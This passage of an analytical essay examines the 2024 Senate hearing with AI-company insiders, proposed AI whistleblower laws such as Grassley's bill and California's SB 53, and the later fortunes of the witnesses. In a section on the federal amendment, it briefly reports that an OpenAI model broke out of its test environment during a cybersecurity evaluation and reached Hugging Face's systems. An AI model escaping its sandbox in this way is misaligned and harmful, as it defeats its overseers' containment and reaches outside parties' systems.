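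To explain, she asked whether a safety team works on a product from the start or gets it a couple of weeks before the deadline. She immediately added, "I'm not trying to refer to any specific incidents at OpenAI", and said she was drawing on public reports and what she had heard across the industry. People at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to help them slow down. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said the answer depended on how fast the company's research progressed, and that she had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right.

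Her answer about Altman's testimony may be the most valuable thing she said about OpenAI. She had helped to remove him as a director, so she was conceding a point against her own side. Her answer also gave the senators a reason to ask for details whenever a company promises "extensive testing". But it was cautiously worded, because a description can be accurate and still leave out nearly everything a regulator would want to know.

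### Harris's unnamed companies

Harris left names out of most of his stories. He said tech companies think of themselves as people running from a bear, which represents the regulator. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only needs to point to a competitor that is doing a worse job on safety. He said "at least two of the very biggest tech companies" used this metaphor, but not which two, who there used it, or whether it had ever affected a decision.

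When Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded safety work, Harris recalled a friend of a friend from his early days at Facebook who avoided teams like Harris's. Those teams succeeded by preventing problems, which left them nothing to show at a performance review. Harris had also heard of staff having to prove that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. The point is plausible, and Mitchell made it independently in her written statement, noting that nobody gets promoted for bad headlines that never appear. But it is weak evidence about Meta, because Harris's account was second-hand and he said he had heard the same thing across the industry.

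Harris was more concrete about Meta's history. He said that in 2018 Facebook tried to replace some viral videos with posts from friends and family, and that TikTok took the audience that wanted the videos. Facebook had announced the policy at the time, and the closure of his two former teams was also public. He did not describe any internal discussion of either decision.

Harris's written statement is three pages long and is followed by a list of ten appendices. These include quotations from ten chief executives who had called for regulation or guidelines, a report by the advocacy group Free Press on shrinking safety teams, and articles and guidance that Harris had helped write. All of it was already public or compiled from public sources, but it still helped the senators because Harris knew the field and had picked out what was worth reading.

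The New York Times article, included as an appendix, contained more about how AI companies make decisions than any of the testimony did. Its reporters had interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers and obtained corporate documents. They described a meeting at Google on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a group of executives that the company was going ahead with its own chatbot and would fast-track approvals through a "green lane". One slide included a question about what they were missing to speed up the approvals. A Google spokeswoman told the newspaper that the group did not have the power to decide how to release the products.

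None of the four witnesses offered anything as detailed as that. The comparison suggests that journalism is a better way to get facts out, at least when a newspaper has the time and the sources. Harris had only a few minutes to speak, in public and under his own name, whereas a reporter can promise several people anonymity, collect documents from them and ask the company to respond before publishing.

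His newest facts came from work he did after leaving Meta. While preparing an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he had contacted companies about Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that he criticised Hugging Face for hosting. One of them, Runway ML, then removed its copy from Hugging Face, "perhaps in response to my outreach, perhaps not". He had never worked for these companies, so he could name them freely and was more specific about them than about Meta.

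### Mitchell's personal capacity

Mitchell testified in a personal capacity, so Hugging Face was not answerable for her opinions. This did not free her from anything she had signed there or at Google, but she could still discuss her job. When Blumenthal asked about open-source models, she said she worked on the subject professionally and explained a system she had helped build at Hugging Face. It lets people who share a model require others to identify themselves or complete a training course before using it.

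Mitchell was less forthcoming about Google. She wrote that promotions and raises there pushed staff to launch as much as possible without first working out the effects. She invented model cards partly so that a piece of ethical work would count as a launch. She also thanked Google executives for their kindness and support in letting her start her team. In answer to Blumenthal's question about Leike, she said that companies like having responsible AI teams to tell senators about but usually leave those teams out of the room for critical decisions. She was probably referring to her own experience, but she spoke about technology companies in general.

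The most detailed incident in her statement dates from 2015, when she was at Microsoft. She gave her AI system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. It had learned from pictures with mostly cheerful captions. The story explains why she turned to ethics, but it concerns a research prototype from nine years before the hearing.

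Mitchell told the senators that much of the data used in machine learning comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages. She called this insider knowledge, but it was already public, since OpenAI had listed Common Crawl among GPT-3's sources in 2020. It was still worth telling senators who may not have known it, because she went on to suggest that the government could help the organisation check its data before releasing it.

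Her clearest refusal concerned how to find images of child abuse in training data, which she would explain to Blumenthal only in private. She added that searching for such images probably breaks several laws, even if the researcher wants to remove them. It isn't publicly known whether they ever had that conversation.

### Five ways to answer

The witnesses used five methods to say something useful without revealing what they could not or would not reveal. Citing published reports is the safest, because a company can hardly claim that a newspaper story is still a secret, but it can leave doubt, as Toner's answer about India did. A witness can also generalise across companies, which protects former colleagues but does not accuse any particular company.

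Saunders mostly gave conclusions without technical detail. He told the senators that staff could have stolen GPT-4 but not how, so a thief would have learned little from him. Such a conclusion gives an investigator somewhere to start, though it may itself be confidential. Before answering Hawley, Toner stated a limit on what she would say, which warned him that her answer would be incomplete. Mitchell offered to follow up privately, which works only if someone accepts.

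| Witness | Question | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Blumenthal: what did you mean by fragile guardrails? | Microsoft's launch in India and the rush to release GPT-4o | Citing published reports |
| Toner | Hawley: what inaccurate information did Altman give the board? | Named the deployment safety board but not what Altman had said about it | Stating a limit aloud, then citing published reports |
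| Toner | Hawley: was Altman's account of OpenAI's testing accurate? | It could be, but how much testing is enough? | Generalising across companies |
| Saunders | Blumenthal: do you agree with Leike's criticisms? | OpenAI was not ready for models with catastrophic risks | Conclusion without technical detail |
| Saunders | Blumenthal: do incentives at the companies favour safety? | OpenAI set release dates first and fitted safety work around them | Conclusion without technical detail |
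| Harris | Blumenthal: have safety teams shrunk at every company? | Broadly yes, though TikTok had been hiring | Citing published reports, with one observation of his own |
| Harris | Blumenthal: do incentives at the companies favour safety? | Safety staff struggle to show results at performance reviews | Generalising across companies |
| Mitchell | Blumenthal: do you agree with Leike's criticisms? | Yes; companies leave responsible AI staff out of critical decisions | Generalising across companies |
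| Mitchell | Blumenthal: how can companies keep abuse images out of training data? | Techniques exist, but she would not describe them in public | Stating a limit aloud and offering a private follow-up |
| Toner and Mitchell | Padilla: what do you think of the US AI Safety Institute's agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic? | Good in principle, but neither knew the details | Stating a limit aloud |

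### Reasons for silence

Only Toner gave a legal reason for holding back, and she did so once. Mitchell's reason for not describing how to search for abusive images was safety. She would presumably have withheld this even if she had never signed a confidentiality agreement, so a law releasing her from one would not have changed her answer.

The witnesses sometimes admitted that they did not know something, which makes a witness easier to believe on other points. When Blackburn asked about Meta's plan to train its models on British users' posts, Toner said she had only glanced at it. Mitchell had not heard that copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still on her employer's site. She also said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and would rather talk about how well a system does particular tasks.

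The witnesses gave no reason for other omissions. Saunders never told the senators that he was leaving anything out, so he may have given little detail on security because of his confidentiality agreement, because he feared helping a thief, or because he had only a few minutes to speak. Harris might have withheld the names of the companies in the bear story because he had promised to, because he could not prove the story, or because the names did not matter to his argument.

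None of this is evidence of a hidden scandal. Toner must keep the board's business confidential whether or not its records are damaging, so her caution in answering Hawley does not indicate what they contain. Her mention of "additional examples" does not show that those examples were secret either, since she may just have been keeping her answer short.

### Opinion or evidence?

The witnesses disclosed a handful of new facts about AI companies. The best candidates are Saunders's claim about how many people could have stolen GPT-4 and his explanation of why OpenAI tolerated weak security. His description of how the company set release dates added first-hand support to press reports. Toner linked her accusation against Altman to a named process and accepted that his Senate testimony could be accurate. Mitchell and Harris spoke generally about how large companies treat people who work on safety.

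Most of the rest of the testimony was advice. CITP Blog subtitled its account of the hearing "Industry Insiders Make Recommendations to Senators", and TechTarget listed AGI and the lack of AI policy as the insiders' top concerns. The senators wanted advice, and by a rough count only about a quarter of their thirty-odd questions were about how companies behaved. Blumenthal and Hawley asked nearly all of those. Kennedy spent his time on labels for AI content, licensing and liability, and Klobuchar spent hers on journalism and election deepfakes.

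When Senator Blumenthal's office announced the hearing, it gave two aims, to explore guardrails for consumers and to delve into the experts' first-hand experience. Testimony can also matter without being new. In *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) found large parts of the hearing "deeply troubling", although he would have known much of it already.

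There is a good case that sworn confirmation was valuable. Before the hearing, much of the evidence about OpenAI's safety work came from anonymous sources, whom a company can dismiss as disgruntled or misinformed. Saunders put his name to his account and risked prosecution if he lied. A senator questioning an OpenAI executive about security can now quote a former employee's sworn statement, which is harder to dismiss than an anonymous claim.

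The oath adds more to a precise statement than to a vague one. OpenAI could in principle disprove Saunders's claim that hundreds of staff could have reached GPT-4, if it were false. Nobody could prove or disprove that the company "prioritized deployment over rigor", because people can disagree about how much rigour is enough, so the threat of prosecution does little to make that claim more reliable. The methods that kept the witnesses within their agreements also made their testimony vaguer, which weakened its main advantage over a newspaper report. OpenAI had no witness at the hearing to dispute what Saunders said, and no senator tested it.

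On balance, the critics are right about most of the two-hour hearing, but not about Saunders. His claims about security and release dates took up only a few minutes, but they were first-hand evidence about a named company, on matters the public had good reason to care about.

### No written follow-up

The senators could have made up for this by sending Saunders written questions after the hearing, asking when the weaknesses existed, whom he had told, and which releases he meant when he spoke of rushed testing. He could have taken legal advice on each answer or asked to give some in private.

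There is no public sign of written questions to the witnesses after the hearing, or of replies. In August 2026, the committee's page for the hearing had the four written statements but no questions or replies. No official printed record of the hearing appears to be public either, although the committee has printed records of other hearings by the same subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) covers the July 2023 hearing at which Amodei testified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting the Virtual You* (2025), from a July 2025 hearing on personal data, includes a witness's responses to written questions.

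Senators or their staff may have continued the conversation in private, as Blumenthal said he hoped to. But no reply was published, so the hearing's public record does not show whether OpenAI fixed the weaknesses Saunders described.

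## What the witnesses asked for and what Congress did

In his second round of questions, Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had mentioned whistleblowers and invited any of them to say more. Saunders, Mitchell and Toner did. Saunders and Toner had already asked for whistleblower protections in their opening statements, and Mitchell had briefly backed them. Their answers to Blumenthal fill only about a page of Hendrix's transcript, but they gave more detail about what an insider needs.

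After describing his exit agreement, Saunders said that employees who want to report a problem need to know whom to tell. He found it unclear which parts of the government had expertise in which issues, and he wanted a contact who would understand a concern and have some power to act on it. He also wanted legal protection for people who suspect "harm or risk imposed on society", even if they do not suspect anyone has broken the law.

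Mitchell wanted workers to be able to ask questions before they took any risk, for example by calling an agency with a hypothetical case. She also suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff and that their leaders make clear they support it. She added that someone who loses her job over a report may have no money to pay a lawyer. In her written statement, she called for a "government-supported party" to receive reports about harmful practices and false public information, as the SEC does for finance. Because at-will employment makes retaliation so easy to disguise, a law would have to make retaliation easier to prove, as well as ban it, to meet her concern.

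Toner tied the problem to the lack of regulation. With few rules, few dangerous practices are illegal, so laws that protect reports of illegal conduct cover very little. Congress could protect people who report dangers, or it could make more dangerous conduct illegal so that existing whistleblower laws would cover reports of it. It has since considered bills of both kinds.

Blumenthal called Toner's point really important and restated it, then moved on to whether companies reward safety work. He did not ask the witnesses which agency should take reports or how a law should define a danger, and he did not promise a bill on the subject.

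### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley had already published an outline of a law to regulate AI in September 2023, though not a bill. As Blumenthal summarised it at the hearing, companies doing high-risk AI development would need a licence, and an independent body with expertise in AI would oversee them. Companies would have to disclose when people were dealing with AI, and they would be liable if their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm.

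He did not mention whistleblowers in this summary. The oversight body could have become the contact Saunders wanted, but an engineer who went to it would still have needed a law to stop her employer from firing her.

The witnesses liked the framework. Saunders praised its oversight body and transparency requirements, and Harris praised its provisions on liability and labels for AI-generated content. Blumenthal told them he would not hold them to supporting a bill whose text they had not seen, and that he hoped to have the text "very, very shortly". The two senators did not turn the whole framework into a bill before that Congress ended in January 2025. By then Republicans had won control of the Senate. Grassley became chair of the Judiciary Committee, and Blackburn took over the subcommittee from Blumenthal, who could no longer call its hearings.

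Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for the most powerful AI systems. A developer that released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would use what it learned to propose to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

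The bill is much narrower than the framework. It keeps the idea that companies should answer to the government before releasing a powerful system, but leaves out the licensing body and the labels. Hawley and Durbin addressed liability in a separate bill, which would let people sue AI developers over defective products.

The Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed, would give Saunders part of what he wanted, since he had asked for independent testing before and after release. The bill is not necessarily a result of his testimony. The same two senators wrote the bill and the earlier framework, which had included testing a year before he spoke, so the hearing may have done no more than encourage them. If the bill became law, it would help some whistleblowers in the second of the two ways that follow from Toner's argument. An engineer who knew that her company had released a powerful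 model without the required tests could report a violation of federal law, and California's Labor Code already protects such reports.

### Where the AI Whistleblower Protection Act came from

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, eight months after the hearing. The bill's text (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists five other senators as original sponsors: Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz. BillTrack50 (2025), a website that tracks legislation, lists Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as a seventh Senate sponsor. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the companion bill in the House, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases.

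Blackburn, Hawley and Klobuchar had questioned the four witnesses. Schatz had led the senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024, and Grassley had sent his own letter ten days later. BillTrack50 does not list Blumenthal as a sponsor, although he was the only senator to raise whistleblowing at the hearing. A senator can support a bill without sponsoring it, so his absence from the list is weak evidence about his view of it.

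The bill's supporters trace it to events other than the hearing. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 Senate Judiciary Committee press release by Grassley's staff, gives as background his 2024 letter to Altman and the Right to Warn signatories, the staff of leading AI companies who had spoken out in June 2024. It does not mention the hearing. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigned for the bill, also credited the people who published the Right to Warn letter.

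Saunders was one of those people, so he probably influenced the bill, though more through the letter than through his testimony. The hearing may have helped persuade the three sponsors who attended, but no one credits it with that in the statements above.

### Who could report, and about what

The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. This would have solved one of Saunders's main problems, since the older laws were unclear about people who had left. It would also cover private companies such as OpenAI, because its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays someone to work.

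Toner would have had a weaker claim. The bill does not list board members among the people it protects. Her lawyer could argue that the definition of a covered individual "includes" employees and contractors without ruling out others. But an employer under the bill must have paid the person for work, and Toner had a salary from Georgetown and no OpenAI equity.

The bill protects reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or near the state of the art. The lapse Saunders described seems to fit this definition. By his account, hundreds of staff could have taken GPT-4, which was then one of the most advanced models in the world. He would not have needed to show that the lapse was illegal or that anyone had used it to steal the model.

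The second subject is an "AI violation", which covers any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second part would protect some reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, partly closing the gap that Toner had described and Blumenthal had acknowledged.

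For either subject, the person needs only to reasonably believe that the conduct qualifies. Congress borrowed the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law for federal employees. In Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2010), the federal appeals court that hears such cases interpreted it by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

Saunders's remark that OpenAI set release dates first and fitted safety work around them might not meet that test, because he did not connect it to any particular danger. His estimate of a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within three years would probably fail too, because it was a forecast about technology and did not report how a company had handled a known hazard.

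Under the bill, the engineer whose managers cut short a safety test would be better off than under the laws of 2024, but her case would depend on the purpose of the test and what it had found. If it was meant to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the first results were alarming, she could reasonably believe that stopping it was a failure to respond to a specific danger. If the test was a general one and nothing had gone wrong, a court might say that she was reporting only poor practice. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so she could still get into trouble for copying a memo from a folder she had no right to open.

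### Congress as a recipient

The bill would protect reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", the same words as in Sarbanes-Oxley. It would also protect reports to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, the person's supervisor, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. A separate clause covers testimony in a congressional investigation.

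A witness who testifies to a subcommittee is giving information to a committee of Congress, so it would matter little if a company argued that a hearing about possible legislation is not an investigation. Unlike the trade-secret immunity, the bill does not require the witness to speak in confidence. Saunders could therefore have described OpenAI's security in live televised testimony and kept his protection, though the bill would not have covered him if he had repeated it to a reporter outside the hearing.

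### Retaliation, contracts and remedies

An employer could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass people for a protected report, or discriminate against them in the terms of their employment "or post-employment". The word "post-employment" is important for former staff who hold equity. If OpenAI had excluded Saunders from a tender offer because he testified, he could have argued that this was post-employment discrimination. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, he would have had to argue that it was discrimination in the terms of a job he no longer had.

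No contract could waive these rights, and no company could force a person into private arbitration or mediation first. The ban on waivers would have made it much harder to use an exit agreement like OpenAI's against a witness. But the bill does not directly forbid companies to write such agreements or to sue over a confidentiality clause. A witness who was sued would have to argue that the suit was retaliation, or that enforcing the clause would amount to waiving her rights.

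A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not decided the case within 180 days, the worker could take it to federal court and ask for a jury. The rules on evidence come from a law that protects airline workers, and they address much of what Mitchell said about disguised retaliation. The worker would have to show only that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report.

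Workers could lose their chance to sue by missing an early deadline. A worker may have several years to sue, but she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline law gives people just 90 days to do that. A careful lawyer would assume that this deadline applies to AI workers too.

A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Sarbanes-Oxley does not double the lost pay. Getting the job and lost pay back would do little for people who, like Saunders, resign before they speak. They would depend on the court's power to order "any other appropriate remedy", such as letting them sell their equity on the same terms as everyone else.

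### How the bill measures up to the requests

The table compares the bill with what the three witnesses asked for, in speech or in writing.

| Request | Witness | Would the Act provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A known contact in government who understands AI | Saunders | No. It lists who may receive a report but sets up no office |
| Protection for reports of risk, even without a violation | Saunders, Toner | Largely, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company has failed to respond appropriately |
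| Protection against agreements like OpenAI's | Saunders | Partly. Nobody could sign away the rights, but companies could still use intimidating clauses |
| An agency to call with a hypothetical question | Mitchell | No |
| A way to report false public information | Mitchell | Only if it breaks federal law or forms part of a failure to deal with a serious danger |
| An answer to disguised retaliation | Mitchell | Yes, mainly through the rules on evidence |
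| Money for a lawyer | Mitchell | Only after winning |
| Information about whistleblowing for new staff | Mitchell | No |
| No need to guess whether the SEC would cover an AI concern | Toner | Yes, though workers would still have to judge whether a danger is specific enough |

The bill does most to address Toner's problem and least to meet Saunders's first request, which was to have someone who understood the issue. An insider could report to any regulator or any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but would have little guidance on whom to choose. Most of those people would not know how to handle a claim about a model's access controls, and a ban on retaliation does not give insiders a contact who would.

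### Objections to the bill

The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who want it to pass. They reviewed the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. They judged that the bill already met most of the standards for a good whistleblower law, but they proposed a long list of changes.

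They first objected to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they could not find in any other federal whistleblower law. They argued that a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

This probably overstates the burden, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief on both points. But the phrase would cause trouble for anyone who reported early. An engineer who found a serious flaw on Monday and told a regulator on Tuesday would have given her managers almost no time to respond, and the law might not protect her until they had failed to respond adequately.

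Gitau and colleagues recommended deleting the phrase. That would solve the problem without protecting trivial complaints, because the danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

An employer could object that the bill covers too much. Its definition of AI includes any set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, and its definition of an employer is not limited to AI companies, so a supermarket that uses software to predict demand could face claims. However, the bill excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. A whistleblower's report must also concern a risk that cutting-edge technology could be stolen, a violation of federal law or a serious danger, so few disputes at supermarkets would qualify.

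A separate whistleblower law for AI workers would fit Congress's past practice. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has usually protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time, with laws for fields such as nuclear energy and aviation. A general law might be tidier, but it would break with that practice.

Companies have a better argument about secrecy. A worker could give sensitive details about a security hole to any member of Congress, and congressional offices do not always keep documents private, as the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC learned. The bill could require workers to share technical details in confidence but let them testify publicly about the general problem. Saunders did roughly this voluntarily.

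Gitau and colleagues worried more about people who never come forward. A broad confidentiality clause can frighten someone into silence even if no court would enforce it. They suggested copying SEC Rule 21F-17 to make the clause itself illegal, so that a worker would not have to break it to find out whether it was valid. OpenAI's former staff had faced this uncertainty. The change would place very little burden on honest companies.

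They also wanted the bill to mention equity. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of that is equity. The bill doubles back pay but doesn't specify whether that includes shares, and courts have disagreed about whether equity counts as wages. A judge could probably restore vested equity under the bill as it stands, but it's less certain that this would extend to unvested equity. The senior people who know the most also tend to have the most unvested equity at stake.

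The bill would still leave two groups exposed. Workers on visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and a court order two years later would come too late for many of them. Outside evaluators work for their own organisations, not for the company whose model they test. An evaluator's employer could not punish her for reporting the company, but the company could cut off her access to its models. If Congress requires more outside testing, as Saunders and Toner wanted, this gap will affect more people.

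The critics' most ambitious proposal was to protect people who go public after other channels have failed, or when a danger is serious and imminent. The Right to Warn signatories had asked companies for something similar. Gitau and colleagues admitted that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States, and including it would probably lose the bill some supporters. Giving insiders an official contact who responds to them would be an easier way to reduce the need for it.

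### Waiting for a vote

The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, which deals with employment law. Grassley chaired a different committee, so he could not schedule a vote on his own bill. In 2025, twenty-two groups wrote to the labor committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. They included the Government Accountability Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology. A year after the bill was introduced, BillTrack50 still listed the referral to Cassidy's committee as the last action.

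In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, though the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

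All three had also worked on the critique for AIWI, so they are advocates for the bill, but their example of why it matters is a good one. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body.

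Senators propose far more amendments to the defence bill than they vote on. The amendment had not reached a vote when Sayidali and her co-authors wrote in August 2026. Congress usually finishes the bill in December.

### California's SB 53

California acted sooner than Congress. In August 2024, Saunders urged the state to adopt SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it twelve days after the Senate hearing. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 grew out of the fight over SB 1047, and it would be a stretch to credit the Senate hearing for it.

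SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of SB 53. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. Unlike Grassley's bill, it also bans contracts that prevent such reports. Companies must tell the employees about their rights, much as Mitchell had suggested. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

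But it protects far fewer people, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of such a risk would not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group. Harris had warned the senators a year earlier that lobbyists in California weakened bills at the last minute.

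A report that does not concern a violation must also involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. A flaw that might kill ten people would not meet that threshold, though it could easily be a substantial and specific danger under Grassley's bill.

SB 53 also does not list Congress among the recipients. A senator may count as a "federal authority", but a witness would be relying on an undefined phrase. Saunders had worked on controlling advanced models, so he might have belonged to the protected group while he was at OpenAI. But he had left by the time he testified, and SB 53 does not clearly cover former employees. The federal bill would therefore be much better for a Senate witness than SB 53.

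New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Unlike most states' laws, New York's general whistleblower law already covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a large bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they built it partly from existing bipartisan bills and included whistleblower protections.

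The following month they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four other representatives. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the largest developers would face outside assessments. Toner had asked for this kind of independent audit.

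The FRONTIER Act left out the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, called them the best-thought-out part of that draft because they covered the whole industry and nobody could sign them away. The act included a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, could report an AI incident to a federal official, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee for using it.

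Obernolte and Trahan may have left whistleblower protections out of the July bill because Obernolte was already leading the House version of Grassley's bill and expected to deal with them there. Splitting the two subjects was still risky, because the July bill would have displaced SB 53 and similar state laws. Depending on how courts read it, California's workers might have lost a state protection before Congress gave them a federal one.

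The FRONTIER Act and Grassley's bill would complement each other. Only the first would provide the known contact that Saunders wanted, at least for incidents, and only the second would protect the people who used it.

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals appeared. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

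The last two proposals would change an insider's position even without provisions on whistleblowers. Under Schiff's bill, a company that hid a bad test result to win approval would probably be breaking the law, and an engineer in California could report it under the state's Labor Code. Under the SAFE AI draft, she could tell an on-site official who understood the technology. She would still need a law against retaliation, since her managers might easily guess who had talked. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would also create duties that a company could violate, including transparency, incident reporting and outside assessments. But a company that met all of them might still take risks that no rule prohibited.

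None of these proposals is law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. On 17 September 2026, two years after the hearing, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven had reached the House floor.

### Oversight after the hearing

Senators could have followed up on the testimony without a new law by asking OpenAI for its access records, or for the dates on which it set each release and finished each safety test. Saunders had already told them enough to write such a request, so he would not have had to reveal anything more. It is not clear that any senator sent one.

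A senator can act quickly, as Hawley did in August 2025 after Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The next day Hawley, who by then chaired a different Judiciary subcommittee, announced an investigation and demanded that Meta hand over its drafts of the rules. The leaked document gave him something specific to request, and the story was already causing outrage. Saunders's testimony about security had neither advantage, though the danger he described may have been greater.

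At least one of the witnesses, Toner, testified to Congress again. In May 2025 she appeared before a House Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on trade secrets and the global race to develop AI. She spoke as a policy expert from Georgetown, and the subject was how to keep American technology from foreign competitors. The hearing did not continue Hawley's earlier questions to her about Altman.

Congress did pass one law on a subject Blumenthal had raised with the witnesses, AI tools that make sexual images of real people. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. Its two lead Senate sponsors, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, had introduced it in June 2024, three months before the hearing, so the witnesses can at most have helped it pass.

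## What happened to insiders who spoke afterwards

None of the four witnesses is publicly known to have suffered retaliation for testifying. No company has openly sued or threatened any of them over their testimony, and none of them has reported losing equity because of it. Retaliation may still have happened in private. Companies usually send warning letters privately, settlements often forbid both sides to discuss them, and an employer can pass over a known critic without leaving evidence. OpenAI could also have kept Saunders out of a tender offer without anyone else finding out.

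### The witnesses since the hearing

Saunders continued to criticise OpenAI under his own name. On 11 April 2025, Lawrence Lessig asked a federal judge in California to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief offers the court the views of people who are not parties to the case. Saunders was one of the twelve, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The twelve accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to work there.

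Saunders, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright joined the brief. They were four of the five former OpenAI employees who had signed the Right to Warn letter by name. Lessig was therefore representing Saunders by April 2025, at least in this case, though not necessarily at the time of the hearing.

OpenAI responded mildly in public. It said that its nonprofit was "not going anywhere" and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, but did not address the allegations about Altman. One of those now at Anthropic was Todor Markov, the signatory who had accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements. He told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain, because "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and a victory for Musk could reduce its value. By then investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, almost four times as much as in May 2024, so former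 employees who had kept their units probably had more at stake than when Saunders testified.

Toner stayed at Georgetown and became blunter about OpenAI than she had been with the senators. In October 2025 she wrote that the company was doing some great work, such as its research on monitoring how models reason, but she condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. She was commenting on events that had become public long after she left the board, so her duty to keep its confidences hardly applied.

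In February 2025 Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face published a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Harris, who had mostly criticised companies that never employed him, has not publicly described any reprisal.

The people who signed the Right to Warn letter by name seem to have done reasonably well too. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo and Hilton each run a research organisation, and Daniel Ziegler works at Anthropic, like Saunders. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who gave his name, still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. These examples are encouraging, but all of these people had skills in great demand, and several went to work for organisations that share their concerns. Someone from a sales or legal department might have found it harder to find new work.

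### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the arbitrator's order

Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until the company dismissed her in 2017. She had signed the agreement as part of her severance. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir about her time at the company. Meta went to arbitration, a private procedure in which a person chosen under the contract decides a dispute instead of a judge. The day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and making critical remarks about the company.

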